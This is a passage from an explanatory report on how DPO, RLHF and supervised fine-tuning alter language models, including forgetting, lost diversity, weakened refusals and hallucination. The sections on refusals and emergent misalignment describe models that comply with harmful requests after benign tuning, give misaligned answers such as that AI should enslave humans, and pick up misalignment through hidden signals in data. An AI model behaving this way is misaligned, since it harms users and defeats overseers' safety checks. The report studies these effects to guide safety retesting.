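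DPO has a further problem, which Lambert pointed out: the probabilities of both answers in a pair can fall. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))])

where P_ref is the reference model's probability and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a tenant asks whether she may end her lease after twelve months, which she may. The firm's lawyers prefer "Yes" to "Certainly", which they find too breezy. With β = 0.1, the loss for two possible results of training would be:

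| | "Yes" (chosen) | "Certainly" (rejected) | "No" (not in the pair) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| Result the firm wants | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.648 |
| Result the firm fears | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.616 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the model now gives the tenant the wrong answer two times out of three. The probability of "Yes" has fallen by half, but that of "Certainly" has fallen by nine tenths.

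*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that such shifts happen in real models and explained where the probability goes. A model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers belonging to that token. Suppose each list had one number, measuring how negative the word is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 1.5 and "Yes" at −1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the state moves by that amount, each token's score changes by its number times −0.5, so "No" falls by 0.5, "Never" falls by 0.75 and "Yes" rises by 0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the probability moves to "Yes".

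To test this, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on a single prompt with a pair of one-word answers. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of that probability moved to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

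In a larger experiment, training the chat version of Llama 3 8B on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. A firm that builds preference pairs from two nearly identical comments may face the same problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected answers also lose probability on test prompts outside the training data.

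These failures do not make DPO worse than SFT overall. The lost probability often goes to other acceptable answers, which does not harm the user.

### Trading reward against old abilities

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax as training progressed. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on conversations. They then had the model write 32 answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest, and repeated this with the updated model. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only those questions early in training would have seen no decline.

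The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, using LoRA, and training the model to match its earlier predictions. All of these reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best compromise came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

With α = 0.5, a weight that RLHF had moved from 0.40 to 0.60 would end at 0.50. Varying α gives a range of models without further training. These usually kept more of the old abilities than models from the other methods at the same level of reward.

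A KL penalty on PPO helped less than averaging. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common sense, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The replayed text was only about 0.03% of what OpenLLaMA had been trained on, so it may have contained little translation. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training similarly restored performance fully on SQuADv2 but not on French.

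Averaging only the lowest third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. Lin and colleagues suggest these layers handle basic features of language that all the tasks share. They then let α differ between the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model already tuned with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues say they did not eliminate the tax.

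Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, describes a loss of factual recall or creativity as the usual side effect of tuning a model for safety and helpfulness. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for preference pairs that teach the desired behaviour with the least forgetting, in models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

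But this loss of ability now looks more like an engineering problem than an unavoidable result of training. DPO caused only a small average loss in CapTrack, and Liu and colleagues removed the loss in Instella-MoE by changing one setting. The published measurements come mostly from small and medium-sized models, so they are weaker evidence about the largest commercial ones.

### Less varied answers

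A tuned model may keep its accuracy and still lose variety. The RLHF objective itself explains part of this. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

P_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two good versions of a clause, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.1. With β = 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 at the optimum, so the model writes the higher-scoring version 73% of the time. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the ratio is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the model almost never writes the other version. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves the model towards it, even though the difference between a reward model's scores for two good answers may be little more than noise.

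Ouyang and colleagues measured something close to this when they tested for gender bias. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun and calculated the entropy of the choice, which is 1 bit when both sentences are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. GPT-3 averaged 0.74, the SFT model 0.50, the PPO model 0.62 and the PPO-ptx model 0.74. Entropy was lower after SFT than after PPO, and adding pretraining text to PPO training returned it to GPT-3's level. A choice between two pronouns is a very limited test of variety.

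Bai and colleagues also noted that reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy, and found that their large RLHF models had gender biases very similar to those of ordinary language models run at a lower temperature. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) links the alignment tax on unfamiliar material to mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few kinds of answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for the uniformity itself and connects it with the problem of estimating a model's uncertainty. One common check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, but agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right if tuning has made it repeat itself.

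Whether uniformity does harm depends on the job. The firm wants the same clause to get the same comment every time, but a lawyer who asks for five negotiating positions and gets one position in five wordings has fewer options to work with.

### Whether reward training adds abilities or sharpens them

In 2025 Yue and colleagues asked whether reward training gives a model any reasoning ability that its base model lacked. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

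pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical test, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. After reward training, its chance rises to 80% on 70% of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 8 | 57% | 70% |
| 32 | 97% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had a great many. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that it could no longer find some others. This fits the lease example, where reward training could reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes gave it.

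One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Blind guessing on a four-option question gets the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Lucky answers are rarer when the answer is a number, but a model can still reach the right number by faulty steps. Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore also checked the reasoning. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) summarises their result as expanded reasoning capabilities, whereas Yue and colleagues focused on which answers a model can reach by sampling.

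Checking the steps is also difficult, because the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts the reasoning short at different points to see whether the model's answer changes. It also tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make the reasoning pass such tests.

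Bai and colleagues also found no crossover in an earlier experiment on human feedback. They compared a 52-billion-weight coding model with its RLHF version, using the best sampling settings for each model and each value of k. RLHF improved the results at every k they tried, up to 100. The improvement was modest, however, and a suitable prompt helped the base coding model slightly more than RLHF did.

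Much of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to have an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so even a long run of failures doesn't prove that it couldn't solve the problem. If reward training raises its success rate to one in two, most users would call the result a new ability. Reward training can also reach such rare solutions indirectly, because practice on easier problems changes weights that the model also uses for harder ones. The crossover is good evidence that reward training can narrow what a model tries, but much weaker evidence of a fixed limit on what it can solve, particularly when developers train for longer and on a wider range of problems.

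### Frozen chat models and base weights

A firm that uses a frozen chat model can reduce some of these losses. It can correct the model's probabilities with temperature scaling, sample at a higher temperature to get more varied drafts, or ask for five different positions in one prompt. But it cannot restore a translation skill that the maker's tuning erased, or solutions that the model no longer produces.

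The firm has more choice if it has the base weights. It could prompt the base model with a few annotated clauses, or tune it by SFT alone if reliable probabilities matter more than polished answers. If the maker has published the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning, the firm could average them, as Lin and colleagues did with Zephyr. But it would have to supply the instruction following that a chat model already has, and InstructGPT's DROP scores suggest that SFT can be the more damaging stage.

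For contract review, the chat model is probably the better one to fine-tune. A lawyer reads one comment per clause, and no program can pick the correct comment out of 32, so accuracy on the first attempt matters more than variety. If the firm plans to use the model's confidence to choose which clauses a lawyer sees, it should test the calibration of the exact checkpoint it will use.

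## Unintended changes in safety, honesty and factual reliability

Training on the law firm's archive could change how the assistant responds to requests for help with fraud and how truthful it is, even though the archive contains no such requests and no lessons on honesty. In some cases, the model keeps an ability but uses it less often. For example, a parent model might refuse 99% of harmful requests and its fine-tuned version only 60%. Most capability benchmarks would miss this change because they contain no requests that a model should refuse.

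### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help robbing a bank. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo part of this training. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

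Newer models have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026), reports tests of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. All the fine-tuning data was harmless, and most versions were trained with LoRA on only 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of these requests before fine-tuning. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA on general or coding instructions, and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

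The effect on safety depended heavily on the type of training data. In the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although the mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed could also change the compliance rate by as much as 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on the same mathematics problems, although that model's refusals had stayed intact in Cao and colleagues' runs. A narrow task such as commenting on contracts may be less risky than general chat data, but the firm can't be sure of that.

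To find out whether the models still recognised harmful requests, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They fitted each probe on a parent model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Their measure of how well it separated the two kinds of request was

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / standard deviation

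The researchers took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, after the formatting markers that chat software inserts. At the end of the request, every fine-tuned version had between 97% and 113% of its parent's separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, versions with weakened refusals had a median of 38% of their parent's separation, while the other versions had a median of 87%.

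Llama handled the request about robbing a bank differently after training on Alpaca than after training on mathematics. The readings are on a scale where the parent model averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. The reading just before the answer was 1.02 in the parent. After training on Alpaca, it fell to 0.52, and the model began to list steps. After training on mathematics, it was 1.01, and the model refused.

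*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts a route on the output side of the network that turns recognition of harm into refusal. But a probe shows only that information is present, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the weaker refusals. It is also unclear why harmless data has this effect. One possibility is that every Alpaca example shows the model starting to help at once, so training makes such openings more likely whatever the request.

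Some of the measured damage may come from poor tests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. However, a version trained this way answered the safety prompts mostly with single letters, many of which the automatic judge labelled unsafe. After training on school mathematics, the same model's rate fell to 8.5%. The benchmark could also reverse the conclusion, as when Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the mathematics, scored as safer than its parent on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly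 trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could shift a safety score.

These problems can't easily explain the results of Cao and colleagues, who classed incoherent answers separately and whose two judge models agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA answers. A rise from under 1% to over 34% is also hard to attribute to noise. It remains uncertain how much harm follows, because a model can respond safely to an unsafe prompt without refusing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally measured higher rates of compliance than of harmful content.

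### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of flawed answers gives harmful or deceptive answers to innocent questions on other subjects. Weakened refusals, by contrast, lead to harm only when a user asks for something harmful. In a *Nature* article extending work first released in 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

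Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as for teaching. The insecure-code models still typically refused openly harmful requests, so weakened refusals can't explain their behaviour.

The control with the teaching requests suggests that a model responds to the intent behind the training answers as well as their content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this as inference about the author. Suppose a model initially treats a helpful author as 99 times as likely as a malicious one, and malicious authors include security flaws without mentioning them 20 times as often as helpful ones. Two such answers change the odds of malice from 1:99 to 400:99, or about four to one. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of author would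 supply it, so the odds stay at 1:99. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but it may have a similar result, and a model that has come to write as a malicious author will do so on every subject.

The same study identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of flawed data all affect. Removing them from the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence that the directions cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also predict, from a model's activations before the narrow training, how well aligned its later answers to particular questions would be.

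If perceived intent is the cause, stating the intent openly should help. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this by adding a system prompt that calls the assistant malicious and evil to every training example. The prompt explains the flawed answers, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. The model then shows much less misalignment when used without that prompt. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one telling the model to be direct and honest. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries to build in the protection before post-training, and reduces misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on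 a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment afterwards, even if the data is unrelated to alignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% misalignment rate comes from eight questions chosen after the fact, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and compared the results on 240 new prompts. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. Misalignment usually appeared late in training, and stopping before it did kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training partway, but lowering its learning rate to 3% of the original removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

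Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough. In their 32-billion-weight Qwen model, misalignment began to appear after about 40 steps, while its coding performance was still changing. Schreiber and Goldstein trained different models and used different tests. They also counted a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the secure-code version was not statistically significant, so a slightly misaligned checkpoint could still count as safe. One of their runs had to stop when the model had learned only 75% of the task. Betley and colleagues also cite work that found the effect in smaller models, with as few as half a billion weights, after training on other kinds of data, including bad medical advice.

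Nearly all of these experiments used training data written at least partly by other models, which is the best reason to doubt that the law firm would see the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with misaligned behaviour and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. The two datasets differed in both authorship and format, so the comparison does not settle the firm's case, where the data would be written by humans but arranged as prompts and answers.

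A firm that buys or generates synthetic examples faces a greater risk, and reading through the examples may not reveal it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. An archive of mostly sound comments by real lawyers seems unlikely to have this effect, though one that repeatedly included subtly harmful advice to clients might.

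### New facts and false statements

Fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful even when the data has no flaws. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. As the model learned the unfamiliar facts, it began to answer questions wrongly that it had previously got right.

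Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with two Qwen models and a Llama model. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. The table shows their results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights. Attention layers are the parts of a network that move information between tokens.

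| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, known facts only | (none supplied) | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The second row shows that learning to answer questions did no harm by itself. When the model was trained on both known and new facts, its accuracy on other known facts reached 93% early on, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Adding a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of an early checkpoint limited the fall to about two points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

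Learning new facts could plausibly make a model less accurate on old ones for three reasons. It might learn to produce an answer whether or not it knows one, it might run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names but by no more than four with a million codes, although the model learned just as many facts in both cases. When they mixed pieces of code into the names, the loss of accuracy grew steadily as the model's representations of the invented places became more similar to those of real cities.

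Their mathematical account treats each subject's internal representation as a key, k, for looking up an answer. For a single training step on a new fact,

change in an answer's score for an old subject ≈ η × (push towards the new answer) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two keys overlap. Milan moves to Greece once that score passes Italy's. New facts with different answers partly cancel, so the disturbance grows roughly with the square root of their number, and a hundred times as many facts disturb an old one about ten times as much. On this account, a firm that taught its model a new tenancy statute would put its knowledge of older tenancy statutes at more risk than its knowledge of chemistry.

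Interference may not be the only cause. Dang, Hu and colleagues cite evidence in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that some old facts may still be in the weights but harder to recall, though a client could still be given the wrong limitation period as a result.

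Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are limited in scale. Their models had at most 8 billion weights and did not reason before answering, and most of the training data consisted of isolated facts. A test on 15,000 Alpaca examples partly addresses the reliance on isolated facts. In that test, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. The size of the effect is unknown for the largest models, and for training on a few thousand annotated contracts.

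### What a customer must test again

A maker's safety evaluation describes the checkpoint the maker tested. Once a customer fine-tunes that checkpoint, the results are still a useful baseline but are no longer evidence that the model in use is safe. Qi and colleagues argued that a company fine-tuning a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, must invest as much in safety as the original maker did. Fine-tuning with LoRA carries the same risk, since most of the versions that Cao and colleagues tested used it. Removing the LoRA correction, however, restores the parent model, and the maker's tests apply again. Because random seeds alone can change the outcome, a company has to test the exact version it will deploy, and test again each time it retrains, whatever the law requires.

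For refusals, the firm should send the same harmful requests to the parent and the fine-tuned model, with the same settings, and have someone read a sample of the answers to catch incoherent ones. A small test isn't enough, because a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests still has a 13% chance of refusing all 100 in a test of that size. The firm also needs to include legitimate requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how a particular fraud worked, because fine-tuning can also make a model too cautious, as CapTrack found with incomplete tasks.

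Tests for emergent misalignment should use open questions unrelated to contracts, with the system prompt the assistant will have in deployment. Some questions should resemble the training examples in format, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends measuring the change from the parent model and comparing it with the change in a model trained on similar but harmless data. The first comparison helps identify faults the parent already had, and the second helps separate the effect of the particular training data from the drift that any training causes.

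To test factual reliability, the firm could collect several hundred legal questions that the parent model answers correctly every time, keep them out of the training data and count how many the fine-tuned model gets wrong. The set should include questions about the statutes and cases most similar to anything new in the archive.

Some of the original safeguards may survive fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor fitted on the parent model and applied to the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of each request will still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. On requests from unfamiliar sources, however, their probes were less accurate even in the parent, and they kept a median of 84% of the original separation in versions with weakened refusals. Such a monitor would need testing on the kinds of request the firm's clients send.

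## How to fine-tune with less damage

Some of the damage that researchers attribute to fine-tuning may come from the settings they chose. These include the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) and the number of passes through the data. Most people keep whichever combination scores best on the new task. Two groups have argued that, with slightly different settings, the same models would have learned almost as much and kept their other abilities nearly intact. If that holds in general, the law firm could preserve most of its parent model's abilities with ordinary SFT.

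### Smaller learning rates

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models on two specialised tasks. In MedCalc, the model reads a note about a patient and works out a medical quantity, such as a risk score. In ESCI, it judges whether a product matches what a customer searched for. For each run they kept the checkpoint that did best on the new task, then tested it on instruction following, school mathematics and coding. These are the MedCalc results, in per cent, at two learning rates:

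| Model | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | General score | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |

The higher learning rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered the general score by 31. With Gemma, it brought no gain to offset the loss. Lin and colleagues point out that many of the earlier reports of severe forgetting used learning rates at least as high as the higher one here.

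They also derived an upper limit on the damage. If training improves the model's predictions of the new data by an amount G, in steps of size s, then

rise in loss on old data ≤ k₁G + k₂G²s

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Shrinking the steps removes the second term but not the first, so small steps alone can't guarantee that nothing is lost. The derivation treats each step as a blend of the model's output probabilities with those of the training data, which is only roughly what SFT does.

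The largest safe step is also smaller when the training answers contain more tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Four times as many such tokens per answer halve the largest safe step. This may explain why the higher rate did little extra harm on ESCI when the training answers were labels with no reasoning. The firm's marginal comments are short, which should help, but the model may assign lower probabilities to lawyers' phrasing than to a product label.

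### Giving improbable tokens less weight

If improbable tokens do most of the damage, a trainer could make them count for less. Lin and colleagues call their version of this token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR). It multiplies each token's loss by

weight = p^(1/τ)

where p is the probability the model currently gives the token, and τ follows the typical token loss in the batch. With τ = 0.5, a token at p = 0.9 keeps 81% of its loss and a token at p = 0.1 keeps 1%, unless a fixed minimum weight applies. If training on the easier tokens lifts the second one to 0.5, its weight rises to 25%, so the model takes up difficult material gradually. Prashant and colleagues had a similar idea when they took smaller steps on batches with a high loss.

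At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. But plain SFT at the lower rate reached a general score of 69.2 with about the same MedCalc score, so the learning rate mattered far more than the new loss. At the lower rate, TALR raised the general score by about two and a half points and lowered the MedCalc score by more than three.

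TALR gives less weight to improbable tokens, which may include some that the firm wants the model to learn. Most tokens in the MedCalc answers were already easy for the models to predict, but some of the hard ones contained the medical knowledge itself, such as a conversion factor for drug doses. In a contract archive, the improbable tokens might be those in the firm's unusual rules.

### Choosing settings for what the model keeps

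Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, went back to experiments that had made SFT look especially bad. They reran several of those by Chen and colleagues, using the released data, and then changed only the learning rate and the batch size. Each cell below gives the change on the new task and then the average change on five others, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | SFT, high rate, large batches | SFT, lower rate, smaller batches | Reward training |
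|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

This is strong evidence against the idea that SFT causes forgetting because the model being trained didn't write the answers. Both SFT columns use the same answers, yet one shows little of the forgetting seen in the other. Reward training still has a small advantage in the 1-billion-weight model. The rerun also leaves out Countdown, the number puzzle on which SFT had destroyed Llama's conversational ability, because the released training examples for it contain no reasoning.

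Joshi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. They tried SFT at seven learning rates and three batch sizes, always with two passes through the data, and did the same for SDFT, the self-distillation method. From each set of runs they selected the one with the best sum of gain on the new task and average change on nine other kinds of test:

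| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

If the chemistry run had been selected by its chemistry score alone, SFT would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry and lost another 7.1 on the other tests. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it too could forget badly when the other tests were ignored.

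The bar exam is the task most like the law firm's, and settings alone did not explain SFT's losses there. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. In the SFT run from the table, the mathematics score fell from 72.3% to 52.9% and the instruction-following score from 73.3% to 50.4%. SDFT preserved the mathematics score, but instruction following fell just as much. A model twice the size lost less on average after SFT, though its mathematics score still fell by almost 20 points.

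The averages hide some losses, so even the good results look better than they are. The chemistry run that lost 1.4 points on average lost nine points in instruction following but gained almost six in coding. Scores also fell much more on tests that require a written answer than on multiple-choice tests. At the highest learning rate, the average loss was 20 to 49 points on written-answer tests and 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. A firm that checked only multiple-choice scores could easily miss the damage.

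Poor settings explain much of the reported forgetting, and probably most of it in some well-known experiments, but they don't explain all of it. When Zuin and colleagues compared methods across a range of learning rates, self-distillation still kept more general ability than SFT in most cases. New work also continues to report large losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) reports that SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. In one of its tests, the share of correct mathematics answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the requested format.

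Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and the size of the weight changes, but neither distinguished the runs that caused severe forgetting from the rest. The trainer therefore has to test old abilities while searching for good settings. Three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of run as all nine. A simple search also worked fairly well. It starts with small batches and a middling learning rate, then tries a lower rate if old abilities drop by more than two points on average and a higher one if they don't. This took four runs instead of 21. It found the best run for chemistry and tool use, and one 2.7 points worse than the best for the bar exam. The benchmarks were in English, so the firm would have to add a Spanish one.

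### Replay with the parent's own text

A low learning rate limits damage without any information about what the model should keep. Replay supplies that information by including old material in the training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues minimise

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(parent ‖ new model), measured on replay text

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, which applies to answers to the training prompts, this one applies to text unrelated to the new task, which is where forgetting happens. It also uses the parent's probabilities as weights, so lost answers count heavily.

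Few outsiders have a model's pretraining data, but a language model can generate text that resembles it. In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues taught a 2-million-weight model four skills in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Each new skill destroyed the earlier ones without replay, but the model forgot nothing when they had it write examples of its earlier tasks before each new stage and trained it on those as well.

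A trainer could also apply the ordinary next-token loss to the replay text, without computing a KL divergence, but this can pull the model away from its parent. In the example from the start, the parent gives "valid" a probability of 0.6, "void" 0.3 and "unclear" 0.1. Before any fine-tuning, the new model equals the parent, so the KL penalty is zero and has no effect, while the ordinary loss still changes the scores. If the replay text continues with "void", the loss pushes the score of "void" up by 0.7, "valid" down by 0.6 and "unclear" down by 0.1. When the parent wrote the text, these pushes cancel out over many samples, leaving only noise. But if the text comes from a source that uses "void" 60% of the time and "valid" 30%, the average push is +0.3 for "void" and −0.3 for "valid", so the model shifts towards that source's word choices.

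In their largest experiment, Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. Replay is difficult with an instruction-tuned model because it learns to write answers but usually not the questions that prompt them, and nobody has a list of prompts that covers everything it has learned. The researchers gave the model only the special token that marks the start of a text. Although it was a chat model, it produced text like that found on the web, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program.

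Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of that drop, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the public training data of Olmo 3. Replaying the Olmo text with the ordinary training loss caused more forgetting than using no replay.

That result may also explain why replay did so little in the CapTrack experiments. When Thede and colleagues removed the general material from their legal training data, some abilities got worse and others improved. That material consisted of answers from other sources, and the models learned it with the ordinary SFT loss, so they would have picked up new habits from it too.

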